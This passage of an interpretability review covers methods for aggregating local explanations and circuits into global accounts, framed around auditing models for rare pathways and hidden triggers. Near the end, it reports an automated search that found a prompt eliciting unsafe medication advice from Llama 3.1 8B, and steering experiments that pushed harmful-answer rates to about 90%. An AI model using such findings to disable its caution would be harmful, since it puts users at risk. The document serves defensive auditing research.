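These experiments did not test whether the importance formula identifies the words that matter most to a classifier. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested this by deleting words from each document in order of importance and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. They used 3,000 sentences with positive or negative sentiment and the full 20 Newsgroups collection, which has 20 classes. Deleting words in SP-LIME's order lowered confidence only slightly more than deleting random words, and the first few deletions lowered it no more than random ones did.

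The likely reason is that words such as "the" appear in so many documents that their small weights add up. The GALE study tested two alternatives. One averages a word's weight over the explanations in which it appears. The other lowers the importance of words whose weight is spread over many classes. Both did clearly better than SP-LIME's formula. The average was slightly better for sentiment, and the class-based score was better for the 20 newsgroups, where a word may matter a lot to one class and not at all to others.

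Averaging over appearances has the opposite weakness, because a word that appears once with a high weight can outrank a word that matters in hundreds of documents. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) observed both problems with Anchor, a method that marks a word if the classifier usually gives the same answer as long as that word stays in place. For one class of toy reviews, the top ten words included "it" and "the" under the square-root formula, and "mouths" and "files" under the average. Their score compares how often a word is an anchor with how often it appears without being one, and its list included "broke" and "waste".

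The average did well in the first study and worst in the second, probably because the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words that each document contained, so every document lost some. Mor and colleagues deleted only words from a fixed list of up to 20, so a list full of rare words left many documents unchanged. The second test suits someone who wants the words with the most influence overall, but finding a rare cue adds almost nothing to a method's score.

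Mor and colleagues also made the computation up to 30 times faster, partly by skipping words that occur fewer than five times. They found almost no loss of quality, but such rare words hardly affect their measure of quality. An auditor looking for rare pathways would have to turn that filter off, which would make the computation slower.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools merge attribution scores by ranking features by their mean absolute score, although the methods that produce those scores were not designed to give a global view. A ranked list is quicker to read than even a handful of explanations, but it doesn't show which words acted together. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) keeps some of this context by merging rules that explain a language model's judgments into a graph that links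 concepts from the same rule.

### ExplainReduce: choosing explanations that predict

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) treats each explanation as a small model that can also make predictions for other inputs, and does not use importance scores. For instance, a linear formula that explains the predicted resale price of one used car may also work for many similar cars. If so, that one formula can stand for the explanations of all those cars.

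The method starts with a large set of such local models and applies every one of them to every input. The loss *L*ᵢⱼ measures how far local model *i* is from the original model's output on input *j*. From this table of losses, the algorithm chooses a set *S* of *k* local models, which the researchers call proxies. They offer three objectives:

- **Maximum coverage.** An input is covered if at least one proxy has a loss no greater than a tolerance ε. The algorithm maximizes the share of covered inputs, *C*(*S*).
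- **Minimum loss.** Each input gets the proxy that fits it best, and the algorithm minimizes the average of these losses, *A*(*S*).
- **Balanced.** The algorithm maximizes λ*C*(*S*) + (1 − λ)(*A*₀ − *A*(*S*))/*A*₀, where *A*₀ is the loss of a baseline and λ is normally one half.

The coverage and loss objectives can lead to different choices. For example, there might be ten inputs, a tolerance of 1 and room for one proxy. Local model P has a loss of 0.5 on nine inputs and 20 on the tenth. Local model Q has a loss of 1.5 on all ten. P covers 90% of the inputs and Q covers none, so the coverage objective selects P. But P's average loss is 2.45 and Q's is 1.5, so the loss objective selects Q.

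All three versions use SP-LIME's greedy procedure and have the same 63% guarantee, although for minimum loss the guarantee applies to the reduction in loss from the baseline, not to the loss itself. In tests that chose five proxies from 100 explanations, greedy coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the true optimum, depending on the dataset. The greedy loss was between 1.25 and about 2.1 times the lowest possible on the training data, but the difference mostly disappeared on new data.

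### Five local models in place of 500

The researchers tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, six where the model predicts a number and six where it predicts a class. The datasets ranged from about 2,000 used cars to 266,000 simulated particle jets, and the original models included neural networks, random forests and boosted ensembles of simpler models. The researchers generated the local models with several methods, including LIME. They measured fidelity as the average loss between the proxies' predictions and the original model's, so a lower value is better. Unlike the faithfulness of a circuit, fidelity does not measure anything about the model's internal parts.

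On most of the datasets, about five proxies matched the fidelity of all 500 local explanations on new data, and sometimes improved on it. Using more than five brought little further benefit. Proxies can presumably do better because each has to work for many inputs to be selected. With the full set, each new input gets the explanation of its nearest neighbour in the training data, which may fit that neighbour and little else.

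In two cases, the proxies could be checked against something other than loss. In a synthetic dataset with four groups of inputs, each following its own linear rule, the proxies closely matched the four true rules, and most new inputs were assigned to the right proxy. For the particle jets, a classifier predicted whether a quark or a gluon had produced each jet. The team reduced 500 explanations to four, and their weights were consistent with physical theory. For example, a wider jet made a gluon prediction more likely.

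ExplainReduce's balanced version also matched or beat SP-LIME on fidelity and coverage, which isn't surprising because SP-LIME optimizes neither. SP-LIME is easier to apply to other kinds of explanation, because it needs only a table of which features appear in which explanations. ExplainReduce needs explanations that make predictions for other inputs, and an attribution graph for one prompt doesn't. To use ExplainReduce on circuits, an auditor would have to run each circuit on all the other prompts and use the shortfall in faithfulness as the loss. For 500 circuits and 10,000 prompts, that would take about five million runs.

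### What average fidelity leaves untested

The average loss can be low even when the proxies fail completely on a few inputs. For classifiers, Seppäläinen and colleagues use a loss that runs from 0, when the proxy and the model give identical class probabilities, to 1, when their probabilities don't overlap at all. If the loss is 0.01 on 9,990 inputs and 1 on the other ten, the average is 0.011, compared with 0.010 if the loss were 0.01 on every input.

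The team's results on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, show how much the measures can disagree. A single linear model for the whole population had a lower average loss on new data than even the full set of local explanations, so an auditor who saw only the average would have preferred it. Yet it came within the error tolerance for only about 60% of people in the training data.

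Coverage reveals that kind of failure but is a poor guide to rare cases. A pathway that acts on one input in 1,000 can change coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. The candidate explanations may not include the pathway at all. ExplainReduce normally starts from 500 randomly chosen local explanations, so there is a 61% chance that none comes from an input where the pathway acts.

If the affected inputs form a known group, the auditor can measure fidelity for that group separately. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) did this for several explanation methods on tabular data and found that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures the largest fidelity gap between any one group and the average. Both approaches require the auditor to know in advance which groups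 to compare.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, set a minimum fidelity instead. Each of their local models applies only within a certain distance of the input it explains, and they define the fidelity of the set as that of its worst model. Their algorithm maximizes coverage without letting any model's fidelity fall below a chosen level. On medical data with several classes, it reached 90% fidelity while covering 40% to 50% of the inputs, whereas existing methods that had to cover every input reached 70%. A summary that is reliable on half the inputs and makes clear which half it omits can be very useful for an audit. But each model's fidelity is an average over its region, so it can hide a few failures in a large region.

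Auditors can also sort the inputs by their loss under the best proxy and read the explanations for those with the highest loss. This takes little extra work because ExplainReduce already computes these losses, and Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest using them to detect outliers. The check could find a rare pathway that changes the model's answer, but it would miss one that leads to the usual answer by a different route, because the loss compares only outputs.

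## Thousands of circuits without hand-picked tasks, and circuits read from the weights

A method has to compare what happens inside the model to tell apart two routes to the same answer. Circuit research does this, but it usually starts from a task someone has picked, such as naming a state's capital, so it explains only behaviour that somebody thought to examine. Some researchers have instead clustered large numbers of ordinary predictions by the computation behind them and found a circuit for each cluster. Others have tried to avoid per-input explanations by reading the connections between features from the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same for every input.

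### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of the clustering approach in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why language models improve smoothly as they grow, and conjectured that a model's ability consists of many separate skills and that larger models have learned more of them. To look for these skills in a real model, they needed a way to judge whether two predictions rely on the same skill.

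The method compares the gradients of different predictions. A prediction's gradient lists, for each weight, how much the model's error on that prediction would change if the weight changed slightly. If two predictions depend on the same part of the model, their gradients should be large for the same weights. Suppose a model has four weights, and three predictions have the gradients (3, 1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1). The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they probably share a mechanism. The third has a similarity of 0 with both. The method converts each cosine *c* into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π, which is 1 for identical directions and 0.5 for unrelated ones. It then applies spectral clustering, as SpRAy does to heatmaps.

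The researchers used the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. It has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens into internal vectors and back. They took 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, and divided them into 400 clusters. They chose only tokens to which the model had given a probability above 90%, since a confident, correct prediction seemed more likely to depend on a single skill. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, because these were very common and had clustered badly in early trials.

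In one cluster, the model predicted various numbers to continue numbered sequences. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but the researchers read the clusters and judged that the predictions in each usually shared a reason as well as an output. They also tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

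Michaud and colleagues concluded that "many, though not all" clusters were coherent, but they gave no count. They also tested the method on an artificial problem with known answers, in which a small network had learned 500 separate subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different ones. But the cluster sizes did not match the subtasks' true frequencies, which fell with rank *r* as *r*^−1.4, while cluster sizes fell roughly as *r*^−1.1. The 100th most common subtask is therefore about 1/630 as frequent as the first, but the 100th largest cluster would be about 1/160 the size of the largest. An auditor should not treat the size of a cluster as a measure of how often the model uses a mechanism.

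The method also assumes that each prediction relies on one skill, which the researchers considered unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the error on most tokens fell in several steps, as if several skills had contributed. Because the method assigns each prediction to a single cluster, it cannot represent such combinations.

### A circuit for every cluster

A gradient cluster shows which predictions belong together but not how the model makes them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) added that explanation in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using the same small Pythia model. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent the model's activity at one point as a short list of active features. They then clustered passages from The Pile by the model's internal activity, by the estimated effect of its components on the prediction, or by gradients.

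Spectral clustering compares every pair of passages, so the team used it on only 8,192 of them. A larger set of 100,000 passages would have needed a similarity matrix with ten billion entries, so for that set they ran k-means on the gradients. They first compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves similarities.

For each cluster, the pipeline estimates how much ablating each feature (setting its activity to zero) would increase the model's error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If a feature has activity *a*, and the error changes by *g* for each unit of activity, ablation changes the error by about −*ag*. For example, with *a* = 2 and *g* = −0.3, ablation would raise the error by 0.6 and cut the probability of the correct token to about 55% of its former value. The pipeline averages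 *g* over ten points between zero and the feature's actual activity, which makes the estimate more accurate. It then adds up each feature's effects over the positions in a passage, averages these sums over the passages in the cluster, and keeps the features and connections with the largest effects.

The result was thousands of circuits, which the team published in an online browser without labels. They annotated the circuits for two clusters in detail, and both clusters turned out to be mixtures:

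- In cluster 382, the model continues sequences. Its circuit contains general features that increment many numbers and letters, along with narrow ones that recognize a specific repetition, such as a second "A" after "A3".
- In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One mechanism handles phrases like "They were excited to", and another handles phrases like "They asked us to".

Reading the circuits thus corrected an impression from the clusters. But these are two clusters out of thousands, and nobody appears to have checked the whole collection. Marks and colleagues say the clusters generally reveal interesting behaviour, and they call evaluating them an important open problem. The pipeline averages effects within a cluster, so it produces a single circuit even when the cluster mixes several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues address this by clustering attribution patterns within a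 dataset before looking for circuits.

The team's quantitative tests used tasks that people had chosen. In the test most relevant to an audit, a classifier was trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. They used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced set of biographies, and from 24.4% to 76.0% in the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. This is good evidence that a person can find and remove a shortcut by reading a feature circuit, but it doesn't test whether the automatic clusters are sound.

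A person also had to interpret all 67 features. With the pipeline, the auditor doesn't have to choose tasks, but the output still needs summarizing.

Marks and colleagues also kept only correct predictions with a probability above about 90% or 74%, depending on the experiment, so the clustering excluded the model's mistakes and close decisions. For the spectral method, they chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one passage. That is sensible for finding recurring behaviour, but a mechanism that acts on only one passage in 8,192 can't form such a cluster.

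*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters text that the model itself generates. The method samples many continuations and groups them by both their meaning and the attribution scores for the whole sequence, so nobody has to choose a target output. Clustering on both revealed kinds of continuation that clustering on either alone missed, and steering experiments suggested that the components characteristic of a cluster influence the output. Sampling many continuations is closer to what an auditor needs, because a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally comply.

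### Reading connections from the weights

All these methods can group only the inputs they are given, so they miss any connection in the weights that no sampled input uses. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) shows how to compute the strength of a direct connection between two features (the *w* in an attribution graph's edge scores) without running the model on any input.

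Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when active. The strength of the direct connection from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder. For example, with a decoder of (2, 1) and an encoder of (0.5, 1), the strength is 2 on every input. Without transcoders, the connection would have to pass through the neurons of an MLP layer, whose response to a change depends on the input, so it would have no single strength.

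Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with surnames. A test on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames have the same effect or whether Polish ones always do. The weights give the strength of every candidate connection at once. The researchers also used a feature's encoder to score every token in the model's vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, the top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko". Sampling text could miss a token that appears once in a million documents, but this calculation scores it like any other.

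To test their method, the researchers tried to work out what randomly chosen features do without reading any text that activates them. They could see which other features were active on the hidden text. In one case they found contributions from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and correctly guessed that the feature they were studying responds to semicolons between academic citations. The researchers did a handful of these case studies and acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would be stronger evidence.

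In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same property, which they call edge invariance, to study GPT-2 Small. They still extracted their circuits from particular inputs, which they list as a limitation. A fixed connection has an effect only when its source feature is active, and small changes to a prompt can alter which features are active. On two prompts that differed only in the order of two names, the model used the same attention heads but completely different features.

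Ge and colleagues also deleted features that were active less than once in a million tokens, because they considered them too specific to be useful. That is reasonable for studying grammar, but an auditor searching for a hidden trigger would want to keep those features.

### Interference

Reading circuits from the weights works poorly when a model has millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues computed the connection strengths between features, or virtual weights, for their cross-layer transcoders and looked at a feature that makes an 18-layer model say the name of a game. Many of the feature's strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

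They attribute this to interference, meaning large weights between features that are never active together on real text. The model has far more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the features' vectors cannot all be at right angles. In a plane, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, but a third vector, (0.7, 0.7), has a dot product of 0.7 with each. If the third vector is the decoder of a tax-law feature and the first is the encoder of a board-game feature, the weight between the two features is large. That weight has no effect unless some text activates the tax-law feature where the board-game feature could respond.

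The team's main remedy brings the inputs back in. They multiply each virtual weight *V*ᵢⱼ, from source *i* to target *j*, by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]) × *V*ᵢⱼ.

Here *a* is a feature's activity and E is the average over a dataset. TWERA stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". In this invented example, the target is a game-name feature with activity 1 on 100 inputs and 0 on all others.

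| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's activity on those 100 inputs | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 4 on all of them | 2 |
| Tax law | 3 | 0 on all of them | 0 |
| English text | 0.1 | 30 on all of them | 3 |
| A secret password | 3 | 4 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.12 |

The correction rightly removes the tax-law connection. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the real feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. But the correction also moves the English-text feature to the top despite its tiny weight. In the researchers' results, many extremely small virtual weights likewise had high TWERA values.

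The password is the bigger problem for an audit. It has the same virtual weight as tax law, and only the one input that contains it shows that its connection is a rare pathway rather than interference. If the dataset did not include that input, both connections would score 0. Ameisen and colleagues also note that TWERA handles inhibition badly. When one feature suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so their connection gets a low score. An auditor would miss a feature that switches off refusals, for instance.

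Another remedy is to study only the features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and the researchers could understand most of the connections. Features that detect the numbers feed into others that act like entries in an addition table, which feed into features for the sum. This is a general account of how the model adds, which no single attribution graph provides, but the researchers had to choose the task by hand. Virtual weights also omit effects that travel through attention heads, so they leave out most of how information moves from one word to another.

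In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central issue in moving from attribution graphs to an account of the whole model. Avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A later study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, moves from toy models to real text, but the model's size suggests that this work is still far from the scale of the models companies release.

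*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) applies weight-based analysis to somewhat larger models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its WeightLens method assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, typically at least three standard deviations above the mean. It uses the strong connections to list tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model on each token and keeps those that do. Its descriptions matched or beat those from existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. An auditor could use the same procedure to look for a single-word trigger that no dataset contains, but it would miss a trigger that works only in a certain context.

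For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use clustering. Their CircuitLens method samples 100 inputs that activate a feature, deliberately over-representing unusual levels of activity, and records which components contributed on each input. It discards components that contributed on too few of the 100 inputs, then groups the inputs by Jaccard similarity, and a language model describes each group. Discarding these components makes the clusters more stable, but it can remove the ones that would reveal a rare pathway.

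## Grouping components by role: ADAG and unsafe medical advice

Marks and colleagues could produce thousands of circuits automatically, but a person still had to work out what the features in each one did. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step too. It traces an attribution graph for each prompt in a related set, then groups the neurons from all the graphs by role into supernodes, which language models name. Because it clusters components rather than whole prompts or circuits, the auditor gets a list of a mechanism's parts instead of a list of kinds of case.

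Tracing the graphs takes little time: the team got through 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors.

### Two profiles for each neuron

ADAG scores each neuron on each prompt by multiplying the neuron's activity by how sensitive the output is to that activity. The output is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. ADAG keeps a neuron in the graph if its score exceeds 0.5% of that sum.

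People usually label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Both kinds of evidence concern the place in the text where the neuron is active. To see whether this evidence is enough, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what had activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

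They therefore gave every neuron two profiles on each prompt, which can reach back to any earlier token and forward to the answer. If *a* is the neuron's activity, *x*ᵢ is the vector that represents input token *i*, and *y*ⱼ is the logit of candidate answer *j*, the entries are

input profile: *x*ᵢ · ∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ  output profile: *a* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*a*.

The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activity. The output profile estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each candidate answer. Suppose a neuron has activity 4, and each unit of activity raises the "Austin" logit by 0.5 and lowers the "Dallas" logit by 0.25. Its output profile over those two answers is (2, −1).

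### From profiles to supernodes

Different prompts have different tokens and different candidate answers, so ADAG compares neurons one prompt at a time. Let *p* be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles on a prompt and *q* that of their output profiles, with negative values set to 0. The neurons' similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

*s* = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*).

If two neurons respond to the same words but have almost unrelated effects, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, then *s* = 0.18, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.5. If one neuron promotes the answers that the other suppresses, *q* and *s* are both 0, no matter how similar their inputs are. When steering, scaling up a supernode that contains both kinds of neuron would amplify opposing effects.

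The overall similarity of neurons *i* and *j* is the average over *C*ᵢⱼ, the set of prompts on which both appear in the graph:

*S*ᵢⱼ = (1 / |*C*ᵢⱼ|) Σ *s*ᵢⱼ(*c*), summed over the prompts *c* in *C*ᵢⱼ.

If two neurons appear together on three prompts, with similarities of 0.18, 0.6 and 0.9, their overall similarity is the average, 0.56, whether the dataset has three prompts or 10,000. Two neurons that appear together on only one unusual prompt can therefore have a high similarity based on a single observation. Neurons that never appear together get a similarity of 0, even if they do the same job on different prompts. This probably explains why so many of ADAG's supernodes for questions about state capitals are each devoted to a single state.

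ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which SpRAy used on heatmaps, to the matrix of similarities. Arora and colleagues compared several versions on the capitals questions. Besides the silhouette score, they measured how uneven the cluster sizes were (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and how many pairs of neurons within a cluster had opposite effects on every candidate answer. These are the results for 64 clusters:

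| Method | Unevenness of sizes | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized Laplacian (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized Laplacian | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalized Laplacian | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalized Laplacian | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

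Both ordinary-mean rows set negative similarities to 0. An auditor who used only the silhouette score would have picked the fourth method, which gives very uneven clusters and mixes opposing neurons. ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is low, and with 16 clusters it was only 0.07. The supernodes overlap heavily, so their boundaries are partly chosen for convenience.

### Writing and scoring the descriptions

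To describe a supernode, ADAG averages its members' input profiles on each prompt and does the same for their output profiles. A language model, the explainer, takes the averaged input profiles and writes a description of what activates the supernode. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and the bare prompts and predicts the score of every token. The description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and real scores. ADAG generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest grade. It repeats the process for the output profiles, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two selected descriptions into a label of one to three words.

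The team compared the language model's descriptions with an expert's, using eight supernodes assembled by hand for the Dallas question. On inputs, the expert averaged 0.779 and the model 0.774. On outputs, the expert averaged 0.648 and the model 0.812. Their scores differed widely on some supernodes, such as "say Austin", where the expert scored 0.665 on inputs and the model 0.437.

The comparison favoured the model in two ways. It used the best of the model's 20 attempts at each description. For outputs, the same model also both wrote the descriptions and simulated the scores, so it may have been unusually good at interpreting its own wording. The result still shows that automatic descriptions can predict about as well as an expert's, at a scale no expert could match.

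A description that predicts well can also be wrong. One of the winning descriptions refers to "state capital cities" and gives Chicago as its example. Chicago is not a state capital, but the simulator can predict which tokens matter from the word "Chicago" alone.

### Testing the supernodes on capitals

Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions with 64 supernodes, then ablated each supernode in turn. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "not[southern capitals]", whose label marks it as a suppressor, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. These results match the two-step account previously worked out by hand.

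Other questions gave less clear results. On one about California, ablating "Los Angeles California" left the probability of Sacramento at 89.1%, so the model seems to have had other ways to get from the city to the state. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, ablating a supernode labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of Austin on the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe this supernode as a broad one for capitals, but someone reading only the label would have no reason to connect it with Texas.

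Addition was harder still. The team divided the neurons from the 10,000 problems into 256 supernodes and examined 18 + 24. Ablating a supernode or doubling its activity never changed the top answer. Ablating "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at about 94%, while ablating "first operand 86" lowered it to about 82%, even though 86 isn't in the problem. Earlier work suggests that this model adds by combining many overlapping rules of thumb, in which case removing one should have little effect. An auditor therefore can't take a weak ablation result as proof that a supernode is irrelevant.

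### The medical-advice study

The capitals questions have a known mechanism, but Arora and colleagues also studied a behaviour nobody had explained, unsafe advice about medication. In 2025, a team at the research lab Transluce had used an automated search to find a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice. In the prompt, an impatient user is unsure what medicine to take. The team also wrote 150 variants with much the same meaning, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. Small changes in wording evidently made a large difference, but comparing the answers did not show why.

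ADAG traced a graph for every variant, at the point just before the model began its answer, and sorted the neurons into 20 supernodes. The researchers then steered the model on the original prompt by setting each supernode's activity to zero or doubling it. They sampled 50 answers and had a language model judge whether each was harmful and whether it was coherent. An answer counted as harmful if, for example, it suggested taking medicine without first checking what it was. Without steering, 28% of answers were harmful and 5% were incoherent.

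| Supernode's label | Neurons | Harmful (incoherent) when ablated | Harmful (incoherent) when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% (21%) | 20% (7%) |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% (7%) | 90% (13%) |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% (0%) | 52% (9%) |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% (0%) | 38% (16%) |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% (12%) | 38% (10%) |
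| safety refusal trigger | 22 | 28% (12%) | 66% (24%) |
| advice safety refusal | 17 | 46% (21%) | 42% (10%) |

The first two supernodes had by far the largest effects. One responds to the mention of medicine and makes the model more cautious, so ablating it raised the rate of harmful answers to 88%. The other responds to a word of complaint in the prompt, and doubling it raised the rate to 90%. Some answers were garbled, but even if every garbled answer was counted as harmful, 67% of answers in the first case and 77% in the second were both harmful and coherent.

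The study did not include a control with randomly chosen neurons, which would show how often any disturbance of this size makes the model less careful. The other 18 supernodes are a rough substitute. For ten of them, both ablating and doubling the supernode raised the rate. This suggests that steering in either direction tends to make the model less cautious, or that the 28% baseline was low by chance, since a rate based on 50 answers has a standard error of about six points. But none of the 18 raised the rate above 66%, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the two large effects.

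Several labels would have misled an auditor:

- "Medication safety deflection" sounds protective. Ablating it should then have produced more harmful answers, but there were none.
- "Unsafe pill advice framing" sounds dangerous, but ablating it doubled the rate, to 56%.
- "Safety refusal trigger" sounds like something to strengthen. Doubling it raised the rate to 66% and made almost a quarter of the answers incoherent.

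Correlations were no more reliable. For each supernode, the researchers correlated its attribution score with the share of harmful answers across the variants. The two most effective supernodes had strong correlations in the expected directions, −0.70 and +0.71. But an auditor who ranked supernodes by correlation and skipped the steering would have put "advice safety refusal" first, at +0.74, even though the rate of harmful answers rose whether the researchers ablated or doubled it. Wording that makes harmful answers more likely may also activate neurons that resist them, or neurons that have little effect.

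Ablating the "urgent medication reminders" supernode eliminated harmful answers without making any answer incoherent. But Arora and colleagues note that it acts mainly at the last token before the answer and seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, so ablating it may also impair other behavior. They did not test for this. They also call the same supernode "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper, so its label is uncertain.

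The study reduced 150 graphs to 20 supernodes and identified two, containing 36 neurons in total, that strongly influence a dangerous behaviour. This is valuable to an auditor who already has an example of a failure. However, the researchers steered the supernodes only on the original prompt, so it is unknown whether steering them would also change the answers to the variants. Every prompt was a version of one known failure, so the study gives no evidence that ADAG would find a failure nobody had noticed.

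### Probe prompting: fixed rules and stricter controls

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, developed Birardi's earlier method into a labeller with fixed rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five short "probe" prompts about them. The pipeline records where each feature is most active in each probe, and the rules assign the feature one of four roles. Some features respond to one word and others to a family of related words. Relationship features are active across much of the prompt. "Say X" features peak on small words such as "is" or "the" just before a target word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

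The probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. One feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". Across the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules classified it as a feature for saying "capital". Because the rules are explicit, an auditor can trace every assignment to the threshold that produced it. An auditor can't do this when a language model does the grouping.

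Birardi and Paulo tested the labels on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by trying to swap one answer for another. For a pair of states, they suppressed the features labelled with the first state's names, amplified those labelled with the second's, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. They also tried swapping book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The preprint reports 44,596 of these interventions, and the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

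Each swap had two controls. One used random features, matched in number and in their distribution over the layers. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, up to the same total influence.

| Domain | Labelled features, best setting | Labelled features, default setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
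| Books | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first column counts a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the best steering strength. The controls also had a strength search but fewer combinations, so part of the gap comes from the extra attempts. On paintings, the advantage over the most influential features was too small to be reliable. In the other three domains, the advantage was so large that the labels must contain information about what the features do.

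A person had labelled the Dallas graph by hand, so the automatic supernodes could be compared with handmade ones. With Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, and the handmade ones did so for 38. The handmade supernodes needed far fewer features, amplifying only four per swap compared with about 97 for the automatic ones.

The controls also confirmed that making an answer disappear proves little. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did (88% versus 64% for books). The fall to 0% harmful answers in two of ADAG's ablations is therefore weak evidence about what those supernodes do.

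Birardi and Paulo also checked whether features keep the same role across graphs, which matters for combining thousands of them. Among features shared by two US-state graphs, 77% belonged to the same supernode in both. Another 16% changed in a sensible way, for instance from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and 7% changed for no clear reason. For books, 40% changed for no clear reason, though the researchers suspect that their program had trouble matching literary names.

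### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues used the simplest labeller on their Wikipedia graphs. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it, then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones. It doesn't use the graph's edges, so the grouping doesn't account for how the features affect one another.

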